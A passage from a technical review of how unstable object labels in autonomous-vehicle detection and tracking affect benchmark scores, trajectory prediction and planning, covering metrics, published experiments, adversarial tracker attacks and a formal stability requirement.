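where N is the number of objects present in both frames, a is the number detected in the earlier frame but missed in the later one, and b is the number missed and then detected. If two objects appear in both frames and the detector loses one of them, consistency is 0.5. A video's score is the average over all its pairs. Scores ranged from 83.2 to 97.1 percent, depending on the detector and the video.

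These figures measure how consistently objects are detected, and the formula has no term for class. A detector that never finds anything scores 100 percent. The published definition doesn't specify whether a box must have the right class to match an object. If it must, a person labelled "pedestrian" and then "bicycle" counts as missed in the later frame; otherwise, she counts as consistently detected.

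The scores also make detection look more stable than it is, because each second of video contains many pairs of frames. At 30 frames a second, the highest rate in these videos, a typical object appears or disappears about 0.9 times a second at 97.1 percent consistency and about five times a second at 83.2 percent. Some of the inconsistency came from image quality. When Tung and colleagues compressed and sharpened the images before detection, consistency rose by 5.1 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 1.3 for SSD, and accuracy rose too.

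Besides the rider who became a "pedestrian" when something hid the bicycle, QDTrack's failure analysis includes a pickup truck that gets a new identity when its label changes between "truck" and "car". The tracker recovers the old identity once the labels match again. Fischer and colleagues present this kind of failure as one of the tracker's two most common, but their appendix describes wrong categories as less frequent than wrong confidence scores, and they give no counts.

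They also tested the tracker on BDD100K's validation videos with either perfect detections or perfect links between frames. IDF1, the identity score, averaged 50.8 across classes with the ordinary detector and ordinary links, 55.1 with perfect links, and 88.8 with perfect detections, so detector errors were the main obstacle. This was especially true for riders, whose score rose by 40.4 points with perfect detections, compared with 11.1 for cars. But perfect detections remove missed objects and misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, a tester would have to correct only the labels and run the tracker again.

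*Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* comes closer to isolating them. It compares its tracker on BDD100K with and without a pair of changes that match objects across different labels and give each track the most frequent label in its history.

| Class | Identity switches without the changes | Identity switches with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | 52 | 29 | 44.2% |
| Bus | 70 | 45 | 35.7% |
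| Truck | 219 | 192 | 12.3% |
| Pedestrian | 2,236 | 2,209 | 1.2% |
| Car | 6,018 | 5,917 | 1.6% |

Across all classes, identity switches fell by less than 3 percent. Mismatched labels therefore caused few of the switches overall but many of those among riders, who barely affect the total because cars account for more than two thirds of it. The counts for riders and buses are small, and relabelling a track also changes which class the evaluation counts it under. A track's most frequent label can also be wrong. For trucks, tracking accuracy (MOTA) fell by 1.5 points even though identity switches became rarer.

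On Waymo lidar data, early deletion of tracks caused more than 90 percent of identity switches. Pang and colleagues added a second round of matching, in which detections with scores as low as 0.1 can keep an existing track alive. This reduced the rate of identity switches from 0.46 to 0.08 percent for vehicles and from 0.96 to 0.42 percent for pedestrians. Early deletion still caused 88 percent of the remaining switches for vehicles and 72 percent for pedestrians, mostly because objects were hidden for a long time or left the sensors' view and came back. Label changes can therefore explain only a minority of the remaining switches. They may have contributed more to the switches that the second round removed, since a detector that splits its score between two classes also produces low scores.

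None of these studies reports label changes per object-second or the age of the usable history. They cover detectors and trackers published by 2024, so a current system could perform better or worse.

### What benchmark rules leave out

Benchmarks usually score each class separately, so the record of an object whose label changes is split between classes. KITTI's annotators labelled eight classes, but its official rules page, *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*, limits scoring to cars and pedestrians because the other classes have too few examples. If a pedestrian's label changes to "cyclist", KITTI counts a missed pedestrian but no false cyclist.

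KITTI also makes exemptions for classes that look alike, so a van labelled "car" or a sitting person labelled "pedestrian" doesn't count as a false positive. This is fair to developers whose detectors can't tell these classes apart, but it means that a detector isn't penalized for labelling a van "car" in every second frame. KITTI also ignores objects 25 pixels high or less, which excludes many distant road users. Its leaderboard includes methods from 2026 and has nine columns of scores, none of which counts label changes.

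In the nuScenes detection test, Caesar and colleagues match and score ten classes independently. For each correct match, they measure the error in the estimated velocity. If the detector labels a pedestrian "bicycle", the detected box can't match her reference box in the pedestrian test, so the average leaves out the error in her estimated velocity for that frame. A detector could therefore have a low average velocity error for pedestrians even if its velocity estimates were poor whenever it mislabeled them.

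The sampling rate also hides some label changes. nuScenes is annotated at two frames a second, so a wrong label that lasts 0.3 seconds falls between two annotated frames 40 percent of the time. Caesar and colleagues found that their annotations can be interpolated reliably to 10 or 20 frames a second. Interpolation supplies the missing reference boxes, but the detector still has to be run on the frames in between to get its labels.

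According to Pang and colleagues, the nuScenes tracking evaluation also fills gaps in submitted tracks by interpolation and replaces each box's confidence score with the track's average. They object that this introduces information from later frames. An automated vehicle doesn't have those frames when it decides whether to brake, so a pedestrian could still have been missing from the planner's input during a gap that the evaluation fills.

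Waymo's data has annotations at ten frames a second, so the same 0.3-second error covers three annotated frames. Fischer and colleagues list three classes for evaluation. Researchers commonly report results for each class separately, as Pang and colleagues do for vehicles and pedestrians. If a person's label changes partway through a recording, that person can then drop out of one class's results.

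Benchmark rules for submitted tracks also affect how many label changes appear in the data. If a benchmark permits only one label per track, developers must choose one before submitting, so the file contains no label changes. If the label may vary from frame to frame, scoring by class splits a single path into fragments. A developer who measures label stability should therefore use the detector's output from before any labels are changed to fit these rules.

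### How one label change affects the scores

In a simple example, a pedestrian is in view for 20 frames and is the only object in the recording. The detector places her box perfectly in every frame, but labels her a pedestrian in the first ten and a bicycle in the last ten. When the label changes, the tracker may keep her identity or give her a new one.

Average precision, the usual score for detection, is the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found). For the pedestrian class, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so average precision is 0.5.

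HOTA, or higher order tracking accuracy, combines detection and association:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false detections. AssA is the same kind of ratio for the links between boxes, averaged over the correct detections. The pedestrian class has ten correct detections and ten misses, so DetA is 0.5. Each correct detection has the same identity as 10 of the pedestrian's 20 true positions, so AssA is also 0.5, as is HOTA.

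| Score | Identity kept | New identity at the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, pedestrian class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Identity switches, pedestrian class | 0 | 0 |
| HOTA, pedestrian class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HOTA with labels ignored | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The scores for the pedestrian class are the same whether or not the tracker kept the pedestrian's identity. The count of identity switches stays at zero because the new track is in the bicycle class, and the evaluation doesn't compare it with the old one. A switch would appear only if her label later returned to "pedestrian" under a different identity. KITTI has counted switches across such gaps since an update in February 2021.

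Scoring tracks without regard to labels reveals the lost identity but hides the wrong label, and it doesn't measure label stability either. If the tracker keeps the pedestrian's identity, the scattered errors and the block of errors from the first table both give an average precision and a HOTA of 0.70 for the pedestrian class, even though the scattered errors produce three times as many label changes. These scores depend on the number of wrong frames, regardless of their order.

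### Scoring location, association and class separately

Li and colleagues proposed Track Every Thing Accuracy (TETA) so that a wrong label would not cancel the credit for an otherwise good track. In their example, one tracker follows a van perfectly but labels it a bus, and scores zero on MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA. Another tracker labels the van correctly but gives it a new identity in every frame, and scores 33 on MOTA. The first tracker's path for the van would be more useful for avoiding a collision.

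TETA assigns each predicted box to a nearby reference box by overlap, whatever its label. It then calculates three scores.

- **Localisation** is the number of correctly located boxes divided by the total of correct, false and missed boxes.
- **Association** is the same kind of ratio for links, averaged over the correctly located boxes.
- **Classification** is the number of well-located boxes with the right class, divided by that number plus the boxes wrongly given the class and those wrongly denied it.

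TETA is the plain average of the localisation, association and classification scores. Li and colleagues avoided HOTA's geometric mean because one score near zero would pull the result towards zero. For the pedestrian labelled "bicycle" halfway through, localisation is 1 and classification is 0.5. Association is 1 if she keeps her identity and 0.5 if she doesn't, so TETA is 0.83 or 0.67. TETA therefore falls when a class gate makes her lose her identity, a change that HOTA for the pedestrian class doesn't show.

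Li and colleagues scored the same predicted tracks on TAO, a dataset with hundreds of object classes, while varying the number of classes from 1 to 302. TAO's official score fell sharply as the number rose. TETA's localisation and association scores stayed stable and only its classification score fell, so the fault lay in the classifier. Similarly, their detector's average precision on TAO was 0.26 when the class had to be right and 0.54 when it didn't.

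TETA can also change which tracker ranks higher. On BDD100K's validation videos, QDTrack beat DeepSORT on average MOTA, 36.6 to 35.2, and on average IDF1. DeepSORT scored slightly higher on TETA, 48.03 to 47.84, because it did better on localisation and classification. QDTrack scored higher on TETA on the test videos, so this reversal is too small to favour either tracker. But it shows why Li and colleagues advise developers to read TETA's localisation, association and classification scores separately.

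Li and colleagues report that a class gate lowered the association score on BDD100K by 0.2 points, but the two scores given earlier differ by 3.1 points. Another of their tables gives QDTrack a score of 48.47 with its gate, so the larger difference is probably correct.

Their own tracker gives every object a single label by majority vote over its track. This removes all label changes within a track, but it raised the classification score on TAO only from 12.06 to 13.16, so most errors remained. A vehicle could take such a vote only over the frames it had already recorded, so its label could still change as new frames arrived.

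TETA is no more sensitive to the order of errors than HOTA. The two tracks from the first table would both score 0.90 if the tracker kept the same identity for the pedestrian. A developer who uses TETA still needs to count label changes and measure the length of each run of wrong labels.

It can also miss false detections. Li and colleagues designed it for datasets in which annotators left many objects unlabelled, so its localisation score excludes predictions far from any reference box. A falsely detected pedestrian on an empty road would not lower that score, although it could make a car brake unnecessarily. On a fully annotated dataset, the classification score does include such predictions.

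The design was meant to address a weakness in TAO's official score, which does not penalize most false detections. In one TAO video, a tracker followed a deer but labeled it a goat, so its official score was zero. When Li and colleagues added copies of its tracks with other, low-confidence labels, the official score rose to 62.9, while TETA fell from 47.6 to 13.8.

### Limits of recorded drives

The objects most likely to have unstable labels are also rare in the data. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common. When Fischer and colleagues gave QDTrack perfect boxes on BDD100K, it tracked 13,189 cars but only 134 riders for most of their time in view. People pushing bicycles are rarer still, and a dataset may have no separate label for finding them.

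Annotation conventions also affect the count. Caesar and colleagues list 23 classes for nuScenes, 8 for KITTI and 4 for the Waymo Open Dataset. A switch between two kinds of vehicle counts as a label change only if the list has a separate class for each. If annotators give each object one class for a whole recording, a cyclist who dismounts keeps the reference label "cyclist", and a detector that correctly switches to "pedestrian" appears wrong. Annotators also have to decide whether a person and the bicycle she is pushing are one object or two. Developers should settle these rules before comparing detectors and report which label pairs they merged.

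Dangerous encounters are scarce even in data chosen for difficulty. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about five and a half hours. Caesar and colleagues picked them by hand from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy intersections, rare classes and risky behaviour such as jaywalking. This selection makes the data more useful for finding failures, but a rate measured on it doesn't apply to ordinary driving. Measuring how often labels change just before a collision would also require enough near-collisions in the scenes to count.

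Which label changes matter depends on the vehicle's speed. The nuScenes cars averaged 16 kilometres per hour over those 15 hours. With the braking limits Uber used in Tempe, a vehicle would stop in about 4 metres from that speed and in 42 metres from the Tempe SUV's speed. A pedestrian 42 metres away returns fewer lidar points than one at 4 metres, so her label is likely to be less stable at the distance where the faster vehicle has to start braking. An average over all distances would mix the two cases, so the developer should measure label changes and the age of the usable history at the braking distance for each speed in the operational design domain.

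## Controlled experiments: effects on path prediction and planning

A recording can show that a label changed, but measuring how much the change altered the predicted path requires a controlled experiment. Researchers run the same scenes through a path predictor with different labels or tracks and compare the predictions with where each object went. Most of these experiments don't include a planner.

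### A predictor that takes every class probability

Path predictors usually receive only the detector's most likely class. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced HAICU, a predictor that receives the probability of every class. It is based on Trajectron++, an earlier predictor with separate network components for each class.

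HAICU works in four steps.

1. It links every pair of road users within a set distance of each other, without using their labels.
2. For each past frame, it attaches an object's class probabilities to its position, velocity and acceleration. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, condenses up to two seconds of these numbers.
3. A second recurrent network condenses the combined influence of the object's neighbours.
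4. HAICU estimates the probability of each of 25 types of behaviour, which it learned in training and which have no names. For each type it outputs a distribution over future velocities, and it adds these velocities up to get a path.

The probability of a path is a sum over the behaviours z:

p(path | history, classes) = Σ p(path | z, history, classes) × p(z | history, classes)

"Classes" here means the full set of class probabilities in every past frame. These probabilities appear in both factors, so an uncertain label can change which behaviour HAICU predicts and how widely the possible paths spread.

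A label change doesn't make HAICU discard earlier positions, because it takes the old and new class probabilities as successive inputs. HAICU also uses a single motion model for all classes, which lets any object move in any direction. Trajectron++ uses a vehicle model that restricts sideways movement, which would constrain a pedestrian labelled "car".

### Two datasets with class probabilities

Ivanovic and colleagues first used the Lyft Level 5 dataset, which covers 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, California. At the time, it was the only public driving dataset with class probabilities. The most likely class changed at least once for 2.1 percent of objects. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but 14,500 objects, about 0.25 percent of the 5.8 million with a known label, changed from one known class to another.

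Some of those objects were close to the car. In one scene, the detector labelled a car in the middle of an intersection, about 20 metres away, as a pedestrian. In another, it labelled a pedestrian as a car while she waited to cross less than 10 metres away.

The wrong labels also tended to last. When Ivanovic and colleagues replaced each label with the majority label over half a second, they corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the cases. A tracker with a strict class gate and a short track lifetime would probably have lost many of these objects.

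Lyft's probabilities are almost always close to 0 or 1, even when the label is changing, so HAICU could learn little from them. One measure of this is entropy:

S = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy (S) is 0 when one class has a probability of 1. The number of equally likely classes with the same entropy is e^S. Pedestrians in the Lyft data have an average entropy of 0.01, which is equivalent to about one class.

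Ivanovic and colleagues therefore released a second dataset, PUP (Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction). It has 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo, with 11 classes and the unsmoothed output of a perception system in production use. The average entropy is 1.44 for pedestrians, equivalent to about four equally likely classes, and 1.10 for cars, equivalent to three. The detector's most likely class was correct 96.8 percent of the time on a separate annotated dataset from the same region. Its accuracy in PUP may be lower, because Ivanovic and colleagues chose many scenes that were hard for the perception system.

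### What the class probabilities changed

The main error measures are the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions along the path, and the final displacement error, which is the distance at the end. Ivanovic and colleagues compared HAICU with Trajectron++ and MATS, another published predictor. They also tested two variants of HAICU. One receives only the most likely class, and the other has separate motion models for vehicles and other road users and weights their outputs by the class probabilities.

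On Lyft, the final error after three seconds was 0.94 metres for HAICU, 0.95 for the variant with only the most likely class, 1.05 for Trajectron++ and 2.90 for MATS. The first two were bound to be close because Lyft's probabilities contain so little information beyond the most likely class.

On PUP, HAICU's average final error was 1.35 metres, compared with 1.52 metres for Trajectron++. Ivanovic and colleagues report that HAICU's improvement over earlier methods was statistically significant. HAICU's results are less favourable when broken down by class.

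| Class in PUP | Trajectron++ (m) | HAICU with most likely class only (m) | HAICU with all probabilities (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Large vehicle | 1.54 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Pedestrian | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Bicycle | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Motorcycle | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Unknown | 3.14 | About 2.6 | About 2.1 |
| Average of the six classes | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.35 |

The published overall figures match an unweighted average of the six classes, so unknown objects count as much as cars. The two approximate values in the table were calculated from those averages. Without the unknown objects, the average final error is 1.19 metres for Trajectron++, 1.18 for the variant with only the most likely class and 1.21 for HAICU. Almost all of HAICU's advantage in final error therefore comes from unknown objects. PUP contains only about 200 unknown objects, so roughly 30 would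 be in the 15 percent of scenes set aside for testing.

The results are mixed for the classes that matter most after a label change. Using the full probabilities reduced the error for bicycles by 0.10 metres but raised it for pedestrians by 0.06 metres. Trajectron++, which uses a fixed label, was the most accurate for pedestrians.

The variant with separate motion models had an average final error of 1.64 metres, worse than Trajectron++. Ivanovic and colleagues think the variant's outputs competed to fit the same path during training when the class was uncertain. Weighting class-specific motion models by class probability, such as the fused probabilities some trackers produce, isn't guaranteed to help.

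HAICU did improve on Trajectron++ in the spread of its predictions. The negative log-likelihood of an object's true final position is lower when the predictor assigned that position more probability. It averaged 0.69 for HAICU and 0.85 for Trajectron++ over the five known classes, so HAICU typically assigned about 18 percent more probability density to the true position. But the HAICU variant with only the most likely class scored 0.65, so the gain came from the architecture the two variants share, not from the extra class probabilities.

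### Where the label was wrong

Ivanovic and colleagues don't report errors separately for misclassified objects. They also gave Trajectron++ and MATS one fixed label for each object in PUP, the class that most often ranked as most likely. Neither predictor received a label that changed during a scene, so the comparison can't measure how much harm such changes would have done.

The evidence on doubtful labels comes from individual scenes. In one, a vehicle's class probabilities had an entropy of 2.06, close to the maximum of 2.40 for 11 classes. HAICU's final error was 3.9 metres smaller than that of either Trajectron++ or the variant that used only the most likely class. Ivanovic and colleagues picked this scene as an illustration, and the averages show that such a large difference isn't typical.

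In another scene, the researchers kept every road user's motion the same and changed only the class probabilities. When every road user was labeled a pedestrian with certainty, HAICU predicted that all of them, including the vehicles, would move forward at walking speed. The real pedestrian's predicted path barely changed. When every class was equally likely, HAICU spread its predictions more widely. In a learned predictor, the label alone can therefore override part of the recorded motion, as it seems to have done in Tempe, where the software predicted that a "bicycle" would follow the lane.

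They also show that a wrong label can affect a planner. Trajectron++ predicted a narrow range of paths for a nearby car when it was labelled correctly. Changing the label to "pedestrian" widened the range sharply, and the automated vehicle's planned path changed suddenly. In that scene, the error leads to an unnecessary manoeuvre rather than a missed hazard.

### Uncertain positions and velocities

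A label change can also make an object's position and velocity less certain, by shifting its box or restarting its Kalman filter. Many systems don't pass this uncertainty on to the predictor. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, added the uncertainty to the inputs of Trajectron++.

The extra input had little effect by itself because training rewards a predictor for putting as much probability as possible on the recorded future position. The best score therefore comes from an extremely narrow prediction at exactly that position. Ivanovic and colleagues added a second training target, which penalises the distance between the predicted distribution and one centred on the true position with the tracker's uncertainty.

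The researchers tested both predictors on vehicles in nuScenes, first with annotated positions passed through a Kalman filter and then with the output of a real lidar detector and tracker. A predictor is overconfident if the region that should contain 99 percent of the true positions contains fewer. The percentages below are calculated from the published differences between the ideal and measured shares, and all figures are for three seconds ahead.

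| | Trajectron++ | With state uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Final error, annotated positions | 2.34 m | 2.12 m |
| Final error, real detector and tracker | 3.66 m | 3.09 m |
| True positions inside the 99 percent region, annotated positions | 53% | 62% |
| True positions inside the 99 percent region, real detector and tracker | 21% | 67% |

With real tracks, the vehicle's true position fell outside Trajectron++'s 99 percent region four times out of five, so a planner that avoided only that region would have left the position unprotected. Adding the uncertainty raised the share of positions inside the region to 67 percent, still far below 99. Training only on the second target raised it to 95 percent, but the regions became so wide that they spread into neighbouring lanes and walkways. A car that avoided all of that space would often stop unnecessarily.

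These figures cover all the tested vehicles, most of which may have had no serious tracking error. The additional input also has to be accurate. If a tracker gives a moving vehicle's new track a velocity of zero and a small uncertainty, the predictor receives a wrong velocity marked as reliable.

### Identity switches and broken tracks

Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *MTP*, looked only at objects whose tracks contained errors. They ran the Kalman-filter tracker from *3D Multi-Object Tracking* on KITTI and nuScenes and marked identity switches, where one object's path matches two or more tracks, and fragments, where no track lies close enough to the object because the tracker made a wrong match or the detector missed the object. A label change that ends one track and starts another would appear in these data as an identity switch.

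They then predicted each object's path twice with the same predictor, once from its true past positions and once from the tracker's. The table gives the final error after one second on KITTI and six seconds on nuScenes.

| Dataset and tracking error | Number of cases | From true history (m) | From the tracker's history (m) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, identity switches | 33 | 0.17 | 4.51 | 26 times |
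| KITTI, fragments | 330 | 0.31 | 2.16 | 7 times |
| nuScenes, identity switches | 4,160 | 0.83 | 13.89 | 17 times |
| nuScenes, fragments | 3,365 | 1.11 | 21.82 | 20 times |

The predictor outputs 20 possible paths on KITTI and 10 on nuScenes, and this measure counts only the error of the best one. After an identity switch on nuScenes, even the best of the ten missed by about 14 metres. A planner can't identify the best path in advance, so the error in the paths it receives would usually be larger.

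Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the false velocity that an identity switch creates for a few frames. Dividing the final error by the prediction time gives the velocity error that would be needed, which is 4.5 metres per second on KITTI (4.51 metres in one second) and 2.3 metres per second on nuScenes (13.89 metres in six seconds). An identity switch can easily produce errors of this size on nuScenes, which has two frames a second. If the tracker joins one car's past to the position of another car 3 metres away, the track appears to jump sideways at 6 metres per second.

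A reset caused by a label change has a different effect, because the old and new tracks belong to the same object. If the new track starts at zero velocity, its velocity error equals the object's speed. After one second, the prediction is 1.4 metres short for a walking pedestrian and 10 metres short for a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The averages in the table don't measure the effect of a label change, because they mix such resets with swaps between neighbours, and Weng and colleagues don't divide the cases by cause.

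Some fragments leave the planner with no prediction. Displacement errors can't measure this harm because a missing path has no end point to compare with the true one. Spurious tracks, by contrast, add predicted paths for objects that aren't there.

Tracking errors were also common near the car. In the 0.83 hours of driving in the nuScenes test set, about 1,000 errors involved objects within 15 metres, and about 200 involved objects within 5 metres, or one every 15 seconds. About 87 percent of all errors involved objects more than 15 metres away, where the car usually has more time to recover. Weng and colleagues didn't run a planner, so they couldn't measure how many of the nearby errors would have changed the car's behaviour. The tracker dates from 2019, and the rates describe that generation of software.

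### Predictors that tolerate tracking errors

As a remedy, *MTP* proposes keeping several of the best assignments, instead of only the one with the lowest total mismatch, and giving the predictor the tracks from each. This reduced prediction errors on nuScenes by up to 34.2 percent overall and by up to about 70 percent for objects with tracking errors. If a label mismatch only adds a penalty, the correct match can still appear in the second-best assignment. A strict class gate would remove that match from every assignment, so keeping more assignments wouldn't recover it.

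Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Track Is It Anyway?*, went further and left out the matching step. Their predictor takes the detections in each frame and a matrix of similarities between every detection in one frame and every detection in the next. If a pedestrian's new box is 60 percent similar to her own last box and 40 percent similar to a neighbour's, the predictor receives both numbers instead of a single match. Compared with a standard predictor that used tracks, it reduced prediction errors by up to 57.9 percent overall and by up to 88.6 percent in scenes with tracking errors.

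The second reduction leaves about a ninth of the original error. In *MTP*, average errors rose 28-fold after identity switches on KITTI and 18-fold on nuScenes. If the same reduction applied to them, they would still be two to three times as large as with true histories. This is only a rough guide, because both reductions are maximum values from different experiments. Unstable labels can also affect the similarity matrix if the network that calculates it depends heavily on class.

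*Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) also predicts paths from detections and learns the similarities between them. Using long-term motion as well as frame-to-frame similarity reduced the final error by only about 2 percent. In *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos*, Yu and Zhou (2021) kept the tracker and used predictions to correct its tracks. When successive predictions for a person are inconsistent, their software treats this as a sign of a tracking failure and tries to correct the track. The method works with existing trackers and predictors, but a real change of direction also makes successive predictions inconsistent.

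The newest comparable experiment uses more recent predictors. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, tested three of them on tracks of pedestrians in surveillance video. They replaced each past position with a distribution whose variance has two parts. In one dimension, with candidate detections at positions μₖ, variances vₖ and matching weights wₖ,

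total variance = Σ wₖ × vₖ + Σ wₖ × (μₖ − μ)²

where μ is the weighted average position. The first term is the uncertainty of each detection, and the second grows when several plausible matches lie far apart.

Suppose a detector outputs a pedestrian box and a bicycle box for the same person, with equal weights and centres 0.3 metres apart. The second term is the squared distance from each centre to their midpoint, 0.15², or about 0.02 square metres. Da Silva Martins and colleagues set the variance of a detection to the square of the box width divided by its confidence. For a box 0.6 metres wide with a confidence of 0.8, that is 0.45 square metres, so the duplicate box adds only about 5 percent to the variance. A detection of another person 2 metres away with equal weight would add 1 square metre and more than triple the variance.

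They also compared ways of training the three predictors. The table gives the results for one of them, SingularTrajectory, on video from a street in Oxford. As in *MTP*, the average error counts only the best of 20 predicted paths.

| Training data and input | Average error (m) | True positions inside the 95 percent region | Area of the region (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True paths | 0.91 | 75% | 5.6 |
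| True paths, with tracks smoothed by a Kalman filter at test time | 0.76 | 70% | 3.4 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.72 | 86% | 6.4 |
| True paths with simulated tracking errors | 0.60 | 94% | 8.3 |
| Simulated errors, plus guidance from a predictor trained on true paths | 0.54 | 95% | 7.0 |

In this test, smoothing the tracks made the predictions more accurate but more overconfident. The simulated errors worked better because they persist from frame to frame, as a tracker's errors do. With independent errors in each frame, the average prediction error was 0.70 metres instead of 0.60.

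The best method reduced the average error for all three predictors, by 32 to 64 percent on the two surveillance datasets. For the VISTA predictor, however, it also enlarged the predicted region on the Oxford video from 0.8 to 8.0 square metres, and the larger region still contained only 86 percent of the true positions. A car whose planner uses such a prediction has to leave more space around a pedestrian.

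Da Silva Martins and colleagues exclude both missing observations and recovery from completed identity switches. Their method can lower a predictor's confidence while a match is doubtful, but it can't restore the history of a person whose track has already ended. All the road users are pedestrians, so the experiment doesn't test wrong labels. The cameras were not on a moving car. The training and test frames come from different parts of the same videos, so the same person may appear in both.

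### Why the same label change matters in one scene and not in another

These predictors ran on recordings, so a bad prediction couldn't change what happened next. On a road, a car that brakes for a false hazard records the next frame from a different position and at a lower speed. It may recover within half a second, or a car behind may hit it. Testing which happens requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car acts on the faulty labels. A tester can then run the same encounter with and without the fault and compare the braking and the smallest gap.

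The rules of known systems show which label changes are likely to matter, even without a simulator. The first factor is how much time remains. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead, her label changes, and the predictor discards all her past positions. The table uses Uber's braking limits in Tempe, a rate of ten frames a second, and the position errors assumed earlier. The car needs 13.6 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 42 metres from 20 metres per second.

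| Distance at the label change | Car's speed | Time until braking must begin | New positions by then | Standard error of her speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 3.6 s | 37 | 0.03 m/s |
| 50 m | 20 m/s | 0.4 s | 5 | 0.63 m/s |
| 18 m | 10 m/s | 0.4 s | 5 | 0.63 m/s |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | None | – | – |

At 50 metres, the label change is harmless to the slower car but dangerous to the faster one. At 12 metres, the slower car can't stop in time even with a perfect prediction. A label change at that point can still make the collision more severe if it causes the car to release the brakes and hit at a higher speed.

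The alternative labels also have to lead to different predicted paths. Under Autoware's prediction rules, a change from "truck" to "bus" barely matters if the tracker keeps the track, and a change from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" near a crosswalk can still leave a predicted path across the road. A change from "pedestrian" to "car" replaces that path with one along the road. If the automated vehicle is waiting to turn beside the crosswalk, this change could determine whether its planner yields.

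The effect of a reset to zero velocity also depends on the object's real motion. If a person is standing on the pavement, the reset gives the right speed immediately. If she is walking away from the road, a predictor that treats her as stationary is wrong, but it makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. The dangerous case is a person who is outside the car's path and walking into that path, as in Tempe.

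Finally, a planner may have a fallback for objects that the detector can't identify. The Tempe and Cruise crashes showed that a fallback that reacts only to occupied space in the lane ahead can respond too late for someone about to enter it. A more cautious fallback would assume that an unidentified object beside the lane can start walking. This would compensate for a lost tracking history, but the car would also slow down for bushes and road signs unless the software had another way to rule them out.

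Excessive caution is also risky. If a wrong label causes the predictor to use walking speed for a car ahead that is travelling at 10 metres per second, the car's predicted position after two seconds will be about 17 metres too far back. The automated car may then brake hard behind a vehicle that isn't slowing down. A simulation that counts only missed pedestrians would treat this fault as harmless.

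### Deliberate manipulation

In attack experiments, the attacker chooses when a fault occurs and what form it takes. A high success rate therefore shows that a tracker is vulnerable to a well-chosen disturbance, but not how often such a fault arises by chance.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied an attack on camera-based tracking that they call tracker hijacking. For a few frames, the attack makes the detector report an object's box slightly to one side of its true position, without changing the label. The box is still close enough to match the existing track, so the Kalman filter treats the shift as real movement. When the attack stops, the true box may be too far from the predicted position to match. If so, the old track continues with its false velocity until it expires, and the real object has no track until the tracker creates a new one.

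On recorded driving video from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, attacks that disturbed three frames on average nearly always moved an object's tracked position into or out of the space ahead of the car. Attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25 percent of the time, because a tracker bridges short gaps in detection. Jia and colleagues estimate that such attacks would have to fool the detector more than 98 percent of the time to affect the tracks.

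A long track lifetime preserves a pedestrian's history through a brief label change, but it also prolongs a hijacked track. A developer who lengthens the lifetime to cope with unstable labels should therefore check how far a track can drift before the tracker deletes it.

The Berkeley experiment altered recorded images. In *ControlLoc* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues tested a similar attack with printed patterns and a real vehicle, again changing the apparent position and shape of an object. It succeeded in more than three-quarters of the physical tests, compared with about 98 percent on recorded data. In closed-loop simulations with complete driving software, about four in five attacks ended in a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop. These simulations show that a tracking fault can change how a car behaves, but the fault was designed to cause harm, so the collision and emergency-stop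 rate doesn't apply to accidental errors.

Other attacks change the label itself. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's motion fits its class. An object labelled a pedestrian but moving at 15 metres per second fails the check. In physical tests with displayed and projected patterns, PercepGuard detected about 96 percent of attacks. It could also catch some ordinary misclassifications, but it has little motion to check when an object is standing still or its track has just restarted.

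PercepGuard's false alarm rate was about 5 percent. If that rate applied separately to each of the 27 vehicles and pedestrians in an average nuScenes frame, one or two would trigger a false alarm at any given moment. A car can't brake for every alarm, but it could respond more mildly, for example by ignoring the suspect label and predicting the object's path from its recorded motion.

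## Formal requirements and runtime monitors for stable labels

A developer can write "labels should be stable" as a rule that software checks on recordings or during a drive. A program that checks the rule during a drive is called a runtime monitor. The rule has to define which detections belong to the same object and how long a label must last, and these choices determine which faults the check can find.

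In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues wrote such a rule with the Tempe crash in mind. It requires a newly detected object to receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. They express the rule in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a formal language they designed for the output of perception systems. A program can evaluate an STPL formula on a list of detections and return true or false.

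### The requirement as a formula

With the two longer parts named A and B, the requirement is:

□ ∀Id₁@x. ((C(Id₁) = 0 ⇒ A) ∧ (C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ B))

A = ◇ (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □ ∃Id₂. (Id₂ = Id₁ ∧ C(Id₂) > 0))

B = □ ∀Id₃. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₃ = Id₁) ⇒ C(Id₃) = C(Id₁))

The symbols have these meanings:

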